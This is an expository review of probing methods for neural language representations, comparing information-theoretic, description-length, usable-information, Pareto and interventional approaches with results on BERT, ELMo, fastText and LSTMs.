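For English parts of speech, the entropy of the tags was 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits of uncertainty. The best probe on vectors from fastText, a method that gives each word type one vector, left 0.39. The gain is

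$$0.39 - 0.23 = 0.16 \text{ bits}$$

or 4.4% of the entropy. That percentage makes BERT's contribution look smaller than it was, because most of the 3.61 bits are easy to remove by knowing the word. BERT removed about 41% of the uncertainty that fastText left, and accuracy rose from 90% to 95%.

The researchers used a multilingual version of BERT and treebanks in eleven languages. They also tested dependency labels, where the probe predicted the relation between a word and its head from their vectors. "Love", for instance, is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love". All figures are in bits, except the numbers of training words.

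| Language | Training words (tagging) | Tag uncertainty left by BERT | Left by fastText | Gain, parts of speech | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
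| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

(Some gains differ by 0.01 from the difference between the rounded figures.)

On parts of speech, BERT's gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages and never exceeded 9% of the entropy. On dependency labels, its gain was positive in every language and highest in English, at about 12%. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues concluded that multilingual BERT does not seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline, and that part-of-speech tagging is not a very informative probing task.

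That conclusion is too pessimistic about dependency labels. The researchers say BERT contains at most 12% more information than the control, but that figure is a percentage of the labels' total entropy, which was 4.48 bits in English. They estimated that fastText's vectors contained 3.48 bits, so BERT provided about 16% more than fastText did. BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText left, and accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The comparison also used one multilingual BERT network but separate fastText vectors for each language.

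### What the negative gains mean

A true gain cannot be negative. The control function takes BERT's vector as its input, so by the data-processing inequality its output can't contain more information than that vector. The estimates came out negative because each cross-entropy includes its probe's KL divergence:

$$\text{estimated gain} = \text{true gain} + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{fastText}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{BERT}}$$

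For Turkish, the estimated gain was −0.13 bits. Since the true gain is at least zero, the BERT probe must have missed at least 0.13 bits more of the available information than the fastText probe did. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues give this explanation and say they have no remedy.

The same error affects the positive gains, where nothing reveals it. Each estimate of mutual information is a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the true gain. The researchers also used a control function that replaces each word with a one-hot vector, which records only which word it is. A fastText vector identifies the word too, so in theory both controls contain the same information and should give the same gain. In English, the estimated gain was 0.16 bits with fastText and 0.41 bits with one-hot vectors, which shows how large the error can be.

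A rough check suggests that 0.41 is too high. Counting how often each English word type takes each tag in the treebank gives about 0.26 bits of uncertainty about a word's tag once the word is known. Context cannot remove more uncertainty than that, so the true gain should not exceed 0.26 bits. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues warn that estimates from such counts are too low when many words are rare, so the true limit may be higher. But the one-hot probe can only guess the tag of a word it never saw in training, which would inflate the gain.

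With perfect probes, the gain would be free of this error but would no longer measure anything about BERT. It would equal $I(T;S \mid W)$, where $W$ is the word type. This is the information the rest of the sentence adds about a word's tag once the word is known, and it is a property of English or Turkish. Any other network with distinct vectors would have the same gain.

### Back to "the probe learned the task"

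Zhu and Rudzicz based their defence of Hewitt and Liang's distinction on a rearrangement of the probe's cross-entropy:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}$$

They take high mutual information to mean that the vectors encode the property, and a low KL divergence to mean that the probe learned the task.

The equation supports a narrower claim than this. The KL divergence cannot be negative, so a probe on uninformative vectors cannot achieve a cross-entropy below $H(T)$, however well it learns. A low cross-entropy therefore requires informative vectors, as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues maintain. But when one cross-entropy is lower than another, either term in the equation could account for the difference.

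Together, the theorem and the equation limit what most comparisons in the probing literature can show. If two layers of a network both keep all sentences distinct, they have the same mutual information with any property. The same is true of a trained network and its untrained copy. Apart from sampling error, any difference between their cross-entropies must then come from the KL divergence, which measures how far the probe fell short of using all the available information. Such a comparison can therefore detect only what Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues treat as estimation error.

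Zhu and Rudzicz also show that selectivity, if measured in cross-entropy, has an error of nearly the same form as the gain's. This error is a difference between two KL divergences, which cancel when the probe fits both tasks equally well. Their stronger claim, that the two criteria are equivalent, depends on the doubtful assumption and weak correlations described in the previous section. Researchers also cannot assume that the errors cancel, since the probes on BERT and fastText clearly did not fit equally well in Turkish.

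### An observer who has to learn

The theorem depends on the assumption that whoever reads the vectors already knows exactly how they relate to the labels. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, dropped it. They imagine an observer who starts with some beliefs about the task, updates them on a labelled dataset $\mathbf{d}_N$ of $N$ examples, and then predicts labels with and without the representation. Bayesian mutual information is the improvement in the observer's cross-entropy:

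$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid \mathbf{d}_N) = H_\theta(T \mid \mathbf{d}_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, \mathbf{d}_N)$$

Bayesian mutual information scores the observer's predictions, which follow from its beliefs, against the real frequencies of the labels. A version of one of their examples uses two fair coins. The coins are independent, so their ordinary mutual information is zero. Suppose the observer wrongly believes that the coins tend to match, and gives a match a probability of two thirds. According to those beliefs, seeing the first coin reduces the uncertainty about the second by 0.08 bits. But measured against how the coins actually fall, the observer's cross-entropy rises from 1 bit to 1.085, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits. The value can be negative because information can mislead someone who doesn't know how to interpret it.

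Labelled examples can also add information in this framework, because the observer learns from them how to read the vectors. Processing a sentence can add information too, because the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Unlike the integer code, BERT can make a sentence more informative to an observer with limited knowledge.

If the observer's beliefs allow for the true relationship, Bayesian mutual information converges to ordinary mutual information as the amount of labelled data grows, so the data processing inequality holds in the limit. If the observer can consider only certain relationships, such as linear ones, it converges to the most information that can be extracted using those relationships. Pimentel and Cotterell therefore looked at how quickly the information rises as the dataset grows. They trained probes on 50 dataset sizes, from a single example to a whole treebank,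 in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish.

Pimentel and Cotterell tested this idea directly with random word vectors. A fixed random vector for each word type identifies the word as well as a fastText vector does, so the two have the same mutual information with the tags. On part-of-speech tagging, the random vectors were much less informative than fastText at first but slowly approached it as the data grew, most clearly in English. ALBERT, a relative of BERT, made the most information available in English. On dependency labels, BERT and its relatives had negative scores with very few examples, while fastText had a positive score. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute this to overfitting, since a probe with a weak prior can find accidental patterns in a long vector. They also argue that tagging is hard enough to be a useful probing task, because the learning curves separate the representations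 when labels are scarce.

The theory assumes a fully Bayesian observer, who would average over all the probes consistent with the data. That is impractical for an MLP, so the experiments trained a single MLP with a penalty on large weights. The plotted results are close to an ordinary learning curve measured in bits. The values also depend on the prior and the type of probe, so the negative scores reflect the observer's few examples and weak prior as well as BERT's vectors.

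### The form of the information

Unrestricted decoding causes the same problem outside probing. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm by matching the algorithm's steps to the network's internal vectors. The paper proves that if the matching can take any form, any algorithm fits any network perfectly under mild conditions, including that distinct inputs have distinct vectors. In its experiments, even randomly initialised networks reached near-perfect scores. The paper suggests restricting the matching to linear functions where there is reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise weighing accuracy against the complexity of the matching.

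Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues reached a similar position. They accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and recommend that researchers define and measure this ease instead of the amount of information. They also grant that simple probes may reveal whether the information has a structure that other systems can readily use. One such system is a later layer of the network, which applies fixed weights to the vectors it receives and cannot look up an arbitrary code for each sentence. If one layer marks nouns along a single direction and another scatters them as the integer code does, the mutual information is the same in both, but only the first lets fixed weights pick out a noun in a new sentence.

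## Can the ease of extracting a property be measured?

Researchers have measured ease of extraction in several ways, but each measure depends on a choice the researcher has to make. A property is easier to extract if a probe can learn it from fewer labelled examples, or if a simpler probe is enough. Zhang and Bowman reduced the number of examples, and Hewitt and Liang reduced the size of the probe. Both had to find settings at which probes did clearly better on a trained network than on an untrained one, or on real labels than on random ones. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov tried to avoid this search by replacing accuracy with description length, which combines a probe's final performance with the effort needed to reach it.

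### Sending the labels in blocks

Description length comes from data compression. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a network's vectors for the words of a treebank, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe, a label that the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. A label with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 90% takes about 0.15 bits. A better probe therefore makes the message shorter. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total has to include the bits needed to give him one.

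The online code includes that cost without sending any weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, its starting weights and a training procedure.
2. Alice sends a small first block of labels uncompressed. With $K$ possible labels, each one costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
3. Both train the probe on the labels that Bob now has. They follow the same procedure from the same starting weights, so they end up with identical probes.
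4. Alice encodes the next block with this probe, and Bob decodes it with his copy.
5. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat the last two steps until Bob has all the labels.

If $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability according to the probe trained on those labels, the total length over $S$ blocks is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i(y_{t_i+1},\dots,y_{t_{i+1}})$$

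In practice, the researcher calculates the code length without sending any labels, by training the probe on larger and larger parts of the dataset and adding up the bits needed to encode each new batch of labels. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the labels and roughly doubled the amount each time.

Description length can distinguish between two representations with the same probe accuracy. In an invented example, there are 1,600 labels of four kinds, so each label takes 2 bits uncompressed. A probe trained on all of them tags 95% of new words correctly from either representation.

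| Labels sent | Labels the probe has seen | A: bits per label | A: bits | B: bits per label | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.8 | 180 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 1.4 | 280 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.8 | 320 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.2 | 160 | 0.3 | 240 |
| Total | | | 550 | | 1,220 |

B's message is more than twice as long as A's because the probe needed hundreds of labels to find a pattern in B that it found almost immediately in A. Suppose the final probe needs 0.2 bits per label with either representation. If Alice and Bob had shared that probe from the start, sending the labels would have taken 320 bits. Voita and Titov attribute the remaining bits to the probe itself, 230 for A and 900 for B.

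### Sending the probe itself

Alice could instead send the probe first and then the labels encoded with it. Sending every weight exactly would take too many bits, so the variational code replaces each weight with a probability distribution over possible values. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a prior, a distribution that makes some weights more likely than others. The probe's code length is the KL divergence between its trained distributions and the prior, and weights that can vary widely without harming the predictions take few bits. Training minimises the combined code length of the probe and labels. Voita and Titov used a version that also removes unneeded hidden units. On ELMo's first contextual layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units kept 55 and 35 units for real part-of-speech tags, but 272 and 260 for the arbitrary tags of Hewitt and Liang's control task.

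### Real labels and arbitrary labels

For their main comparison with control tasks, Voita and Titov used the two-layer MLP that had shown low selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's experiments. Accuracy is in per cent, and online code lengths are in thousands of bits. Without compression, the labels would have taken over 5 million bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: control | Length: real tags | Length: control |
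|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the context-free layer, the probe was more accurate on arbitrary tags than on real ones. Measured by description length, though, the arbitrary tags were harder to extract. They took 75% more bits because the probe had to learn them word by word.

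The ranking of the two contextual layers was also more consistent with description length than with accuracy. Accuracy was higher for the first layer with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and for the second with another (97.48% against 97.38%). The online code was shorter for the first layer in all ten probe settings, at 87,000 to 96,000 bits against 107,000 to 116,000 for the second.

Voita and Titov conclude that researchers who measure description length don't need to search for good probe settings. Their evidence supports this for real tags, within the ten settings they tried, all of which were MLPs with one or two hidden layers. But the code length for the control task's arbitrary labels did depend on the probe. On the first contextual layer, it ranged from 477,000 bits with a large probe to 790,000 with a small one. The ratio of the control code length to the real tags' code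 length therefore still depends on the size of the probe.

### Trained and untrained networks

Voita and Titov tested whether description length can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. They repeated seven of the edge-probing tasks of Tenney and colleagues, using the same kind of randomised ELMo as the untrained network. The table compares the context-free layer with the first contextual layer of each network. Description lengths are again computed with the online code and given in thousands of bits.

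| Task | Accuracy: context-free | Untrained | Trained | Length: context-free | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Constituents | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependencies | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Entities | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
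| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Relations | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

The trained layer gave the shortest code on every task. On parts of speech, the trained and untrained networks were only 2.1 points apart in accuracy, but the untrained network's code was 53% longer.

Voita and Titov also report that context helped the untrained network less than half as much as the trained one, based on compression ratios (the uncompressed length divided by the code length). For the first contextual layer, this is true of the online code on every task. With the variational code, however, the untrained layer achieved 59% of the trained layer's gain on parts of speech and 54% on dependencies. Measured in bits saved by the online code, the shares were 62% and 68%. Much of the saving on these tasks therefore came from random weights that pass on information about neighbouring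 words. Description length needs an untrained baseline for the same reason that accuracy does.

The two codes agreed less closely than Voita and Titov suggest. On constituents, the untrained layer achieved 12% of the trained layer's saving with the online code and 53% with the variational code. On coreference, the variational code was slightly shorter for the untrained network's second layer than for the trained network's. Trained ELMo had a clear advantage on most tasks with both codes, but the size of that advantage depended on the code.

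### How many labels to send

The online code adds up the bits needed to encode each label in the dataset, so its ranking of two representations can change with the dataset's size. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, explain this with a curve that plots a probe's loss (its cross-entropy on new examples) against the number of examples it was trained on. An ordinary probing experiment measures the height of the curve at one point. Mutual information corresponds to the height with unlimited data, provided the probe is flexible enough. The online code measures the area under the curve up to the last available label.

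Which of two representations gives the shorter code can depend on the size of the dataset. Suppose one is a copy of the correct label with occasional errors, and the other is the raw input, from which a probe can work out the label perfectly once it has enough examples. The noisy copy gives a shorter code than the raw input on a small dataset, but a longer one on a large dataset.

The ranking of two ELMo layers also reversed as the amount of data grew. Whitney and colleagues used the part-of-speech task and probe from the description-length experiments but varied the number of examples. With 461 examples, the context-free layer's code was 12% shorter than the first contextual layer's. With 474,838 examples, it was 76% longer. Both results are valid, so a claim that one layer makes parts of speech easier to extract is incomplete without the number of examples.

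Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target loss instead. Their simpler measure is the number of examples a probe needs to reach that target. For a target of 0.1, a probe needed 237,967 examples on ELMo's first contextual layer and 474,838 on the second, while a probe on the context-free layer did not reach the target with all the data. Their other measure, surplus description length, adds up only the loss above the target, so it stops growing once the probe reaches the target. With either measure, researchers can tell when there is too little data for a verdict. Neither measure depends on the size of the dataset, but the researcher has to choose the target, and the results still depend on the probe and how it learns.

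### Limiting the family of probes

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information itself. Ordinary mutual information assumes an observer who can use any function to predict the label. Usable information restricts the observer to a chosen family of predictors $\mathcal V$, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach:

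$$H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f(T\mid R)\right]$$

Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that the vector provides within that family:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T)=H_{\mathcal V}(T)-H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R)$$

If the family of probes contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can increase usable information. Suppose one number in a vector is +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and a second number does the same for the verb. The probe has to predict whether subject and verb agree, and all four combinations are equally common. The two numbers determine the answer, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. But a linear probe gets 0 bits of usable information, because neither number helps by itself and neither does a weighted sum of the two.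 If a later layer multiplies the two numbers, the product is +1 when subject and verb agree and −1 when they don't. A linear probe can then get the full bit, although the layer received no new information about the sentence.

Mutual information is very hard to estimate from long vectors. For usable information, the main practical result of Xu and colleagues is a proof that the estimation error is bounded with high probability, as long as the family's log-probabilities stay within fixed limits. The error bound grows with the flexibility of the family and shrinks with the number of examples. A linear family usually needs fewer examples than a large set of MLPs, but it may miss the relationship altogether.

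The researcher must therefore choose the family, and that choice can decide the result. In the agreement example, the layers differ by 1 bit under a linear family but not at all under an MLP family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly notes that a highly non-linear encoding can have high mutual information but low linear usable information. The measure also does not account for how many examples it takes to find the best member of the family, which is why Hewitt and colleagues describe it as complementary to description length.

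### What a layer adds to a baseline

Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues used to compare ELMo's layers, measures the usable information that a layer's vector $R$ adds to a baseline $B$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid B,R)$$

Suppose a layer marks ambiguous words like "walk" as nouns or verbs but stores nothing about unambiguous words. A probe would tag most words badly from that layer alone, and subtracting a word-identity baseline would give a negative result. Conditional probing would give a positive result, because the layer distinguishes nouns from verbs where the word's identity doesn't.

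Conditional probing can also change how information appears to develop across the layers of a deeper network. Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with twelve contextual layers. Measured by ordinary subtraction, part-of-speech information declined in the later layers. When every probe also received the context-free input vector, the information that the layers added to that vector lasted much deeper into the network. Most of the apparent decline therefore occurred because the word itself became harder to extract. The extra vector did not change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

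Researchers have to choose a baseline as well as a family of probes. If the baseline is the word's own context-free vector, a layer still gets credit for passing on information about the neighbouring words. Adding the neighbours' context-free vectors to the baseline would test Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis more directly, though only for the ways of combining words that the chosen family allows. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't say which family is correct, and treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the network stores the property.

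### Accuracy against complexity

In Pareto probing, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues train many probes instead of choosing one, and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto optimal probes form a frontier, which shows how much accuracy a representation allows at each level of complexity. To compare frontiers, the researchers reduce each to one number, its hypervolume, which here is the area under the frontier, but they recommend always showing the curve too.

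They measured complexity in four ways. Two apply to linear probes: the rank of the weight matrix, which counts the independent directions in the vector that the probe uses, and the nuclear norm, which adds up how strongly it uses them. The other two measure how well a probe can memorise. For one, they shuffled the labels across word tokens, retrained the probe and measured its accuracy on the shuffled training data. For the other, they also shuffled the words. Unlike a control task, this shuffling doesn't give every token of a word type the same label.

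When complexity was measured by shuffled labels, BERT was only slightly ahead of fastText on English part-of-speech tagging, with a hypervolume of 0.79 compared with 0.75. On full dependency parsing, where the probe has to find the head of every word, BERT scored 0.57 and fastText 0.40. BERT was also ahead on parsing in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues concluded that simple tagging tasks do not show how much syntax contextual representations contain. The parsing results support this, but fastText in English was barely ahead of vectors drawn at random for each word type (0.39). Unlike those random vectors, fastText's vectors group similar words, so two representations can differ in a real way even when their hypervolumes are close.

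The choice of complexity measure can reverse the ranking of two models. On Finnish part-of-speech tagging, fastText beat BERT 0.90 to 0.86 when complexity was measured by nuclear norm, but BERT led 0.80 to 0.78 when rank was used, and the two tied at 0.71 when shuffled labels were used. The nuclear norm has no upper limit, so the researchers had to set one before they could calculate an area. They acknowledge that the choice of measure affects how much linguistic structure a researcher finds.

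They make a similar criticism of description length. A probe's code length depends on the prior, so someone could choose a prior that gives a favoured probe a short code. The criticism applies most directly to the variational code. The online code has no explicit prior over weights, but the choice of probe, starting weights and training procedure has a similar effect, because it determines which patterns the probe learns early.

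### Can the data choose the probe?

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, proposed choosing between simple and powerful probes by their evidence, which is the probability of all the observed labels averaged over the weights that a prior allows. The evidence is low if a probe is too simple to fit the labels, but also if it is so flexible that it spreads its probability over many possible sets of labels. They chose the probe with the highest evidence for each representation, so BERT might get an MLP and fastText a linear probe.

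In all 28 tasks, pretrained representations had higher evidence than random ones. The best probe varied by task and representation. Random vectors needed only a linear probe, while BERT sometimes needed a non-linear one. Immer and colleagues therefore reject equating ease of extraction with linear probes. A linear probe can even be too complex for a task and overfit. They also found that fastText did better than BERT on some tasks involving word forms and grammar, so its advantage there doesn't depend entirely on an unfair choice of probe.

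This method selects a probe from a set, but the researcher still chooses the set and the priors. Immer and colleagues include linear probes and MLPs with adjustable weight decay, which covers most of the probes used in this literature. Selecting from this set is less arbitrary than picking one probe, but a different set could give a different ranking.

The agreement example shows how much the choice matters, because one vector contains separate marks for the subject and the verb, while the other contains only their product.

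| Measure and choice | Separate marks | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Usable information, linear family | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Usable information, MLP family | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Conditional probing, linear family, other vector as baseline | Adds 0 bits | Adds 1 bit |
| Online code, MLP probe | Longer, because the probe has to learn the combination | Shorter |
| Pareto probing | Perfect accuracy requires a hidden layer | A linear probe is enough |

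Description length comes closest to reconciling the two sides of the dispute over probes. It allows a powerful probe, as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues wanted, but it also increases with the amount the probe has to learn, which was Hewitt and Liang's concern. It still doesn't establish how much weight that learning should get relative to accurate predictions. In the online code, the weight depends on the size of the dataset, because the learning matters less as the number of labels grows. In the variational code, it also depends on the prior.

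The purpose of an experiment sometimes determines which dataset size or family of probes to use. Someone who wants to build a tagger from 500 labelled sentences should compare representations at that size. Someone who wants to know what information the next layer of a network could use needs a family of probes that resembles the calculations in that layer, and more labelled data will not make up for the wrong family.

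Without such a purpose, researchers can check whether a ranking survives several reasonable choices. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) introduced a software toolkit for this in *Does My Representation Capture X?* They recommended comparing representations over a range of probe complexities and using vectors of the same size, because a probe on shorter vectors may reach its best accuracy at a lower complexity. By this test, the advantage of ELMo's trained first layer over random weights on constituents is well supported, since it appears in both codes and accuracy. The ranking of BERT relative to fastText on Finnish parts of speech is not well supported, because it changes between two measures of linear-probe complexity.

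## Does a network use what a probe can decode from it?

Suppose a linear probe correctly tags every word's part of speech from one layer of a network and does no better than guessing on its control task. That would be the best possible result by Hewitt and Liang's standard, but it wouldn't show that the network uses parts of speech.

A probe can decode information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer represents each word as a vector of two numbers. The first is +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, and the second encodes something else. A probe can tell nouns from verbs with 100% accuracy, whatever the next layer does with the first number. If the next layer multiplies that number by zero, flipping its sign for every word would change no predictions, but if it multiplies the number by five, the flip could change many of them. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change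 the vectors and run the rest of the network.

### Correcting the number of a subject

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network uses what a probe can decode from it in *Under the Hood*, a year before Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks. They studied how an LSTM language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the network has to retain the information that "estimate" is singular until it reaches the verb. The task is harder when a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The price of the tickets rises".

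They trained probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict from the network's internal state whether the main verb should be singular or plural. On the second layer's memory cell, the probes averaged 91% accuracy for sentences where the network preferred the correct verb form and 65% where it preferred the wrong one. The difference had already appeared around the subject, before any misleading noun. They therefore intervened at the subject:

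1. Run the network up to the subject and stop.
2. Let the probe predict the number, and measure its error $E$ against the correct answer.
3. Shift the network's state $h$ slightly in the direction that reduces the error: $h' = h - 0.5\,\partial E/\partial h$.
4. Run the rest of the sentence from the changed state.

After the change, the network's accuracy at choosing the verb form rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions in which random words of the same grammatical form replaced the originals. In the sentence about the estimate, the network had slightly preferred "suggest" but now clearly preferred "suggests". Its predictions for the other words barely changed.

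Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that their probes had found features "actually used by the LSTM". The gains from their intervention were small in absolute terms, a net improvement of three out of 41 ordinary sentences and 18 out of 369 nonsense ones. They compared the intervention with leaving the network alone, not with a random change of the same size. But a random change would be more likely to lower accuracy than to raise it, so the improvement is reasonable evidence that the network's later steps read the subject's number from roughly where the probe found it.

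### Properties that could not help

An LSTM has to track grammatical number to choose the right verb form. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) instead examined properties that had no role in the network's training task. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

From a standard dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, they selected the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in this set, so it couldn't help a network choose between the three answers. They made similar sets in which every subject, or every object, was singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples in which the property varied. They then trained an MLP probe to predict the property in a separate set of sentences where it also varied.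 The words that revealed the property differed between the probe's training and test sets, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising them.

The table gives probe accuracy in per cent for a bidirectional LSTM that averages its outputs. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors: property varied | Property constant | Random initial word vectors: property varied | Property constant |
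|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The probe did about equally well whether or not the property could have helped the network. The two scores were within 3 points of each other for all four architectures tested with pretrained word vectors. Much of the probe's accuracy came from those vectors, since it fell sharply when the networks had to learn word vectors from scratch. Even then, it stayed above chance and hardly depended on whether the property had varied.

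The control was imperfect because software selected the sentences, and its labels matched the standard ones in only 88% to 89% of cases. Some present-tense sentences probably ended up in the past-tense set. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task. Each example was a pair of strings made from the letters "a" and "b", and the network had to decide whether both began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into half of the strings, regardless of the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance.

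Smaller networks did equally well on the task, but the probe detected the "c" in them less accurately. Zhang and Bowman found that an LSTM passes on much of its input even with random weights. A network with spare capacity can therefore keep an irrelevant letter without learning to preserve it, as long as it doesn't learn to discard it.

These results show that a network trained on ordinary sentence pairs would have the same probe score whether or not it used tense.

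### Removing a property by projection

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing a property from BERT's vectors and checking whether BERT could still predict words. They removed it with iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property. Its weights for each label define a direction in the space of vectors.
2. Subtract from every vector the part that lies along those directions.
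3. Train a new probe on what is left. If it finds other directions that predict the property, remove those too.
4. Stop when a new probe scores within one point of always guessing the most common label.

For a single direction $w$, the subtraction is

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

If $w$ is (1, 1) and a word's vector $h$ is (3, −1), then $w\cdot h$ and $w\cdot w$ are both 2, so $h'$ is (3, −1) − (1, 1) = (2, −2). The old probe's score for the new vector is $w\cdot h' = 0$, the same as for every other projected vector, so the probe can no longer tell them apart.

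Elazar and colleagues used two controls. Any large change to the vectors might harm word prediction, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. To test whether INLP had removed more than the property, they attached the correct labels to the damaged vectors as extra numbers and retrained the prediction step. If accuracy recovered, losing the property was enough to explain the damage.

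In the experiments below, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any removal. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction: property removed | Random directions removed | Labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
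| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase starts | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase ends | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

(The directions come from several rounds and can overlap. Restored labels can push accuracy above 94% because the labels themselves help a retrained prediction step.)

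Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can decode but the network doesn't use at that point. Probes beat guessing by about 25 points, yet removing information about the boundaries did not worsen BERT's word predictions. BERT may still have used that information earlier. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed the information from BERT's middle layers instead, predictions did get worse, though only slightly for phrase starts.

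The evidence that BERT uses broad parts of speech is also good. Removing this information lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 5. BERT also made the kind of errors we would expect if it had lost this information. Elazar and colleagues hid words from BERT and looked at 12,700 places where the correct answer was a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark. BERT proposed a noun or verb at 200 of them before the removal and at 3,982 afterwards.

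The evidence is much weaker for dependency labels. Removing 738 random directions from vectors of 768 numbers reduced word-prediction accuracy almost as much as removing the dependency-label information did. When the words were hidden, accuracy was 4.67% in both cases.

### How weakly does probe accuracy track use?

Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between how accurately a probe decodes a property and the effect of removing that property, with a rank correlation of about 0.09 in magnitude. This evidence is weaker than it appears, partly because it covers only six properties and partly because raw accuracy depends on how common the most frequent label is. On named entities, always choosing the label for words that aren't names scores 86.1%, so this task has the highest probe accuracy even though the probe adds only 7 points. Ranking the properties by how far the probe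 beats always choosing the most common label, using the same table's results, gives a correlation of 0.77 with the drop in word prediction.

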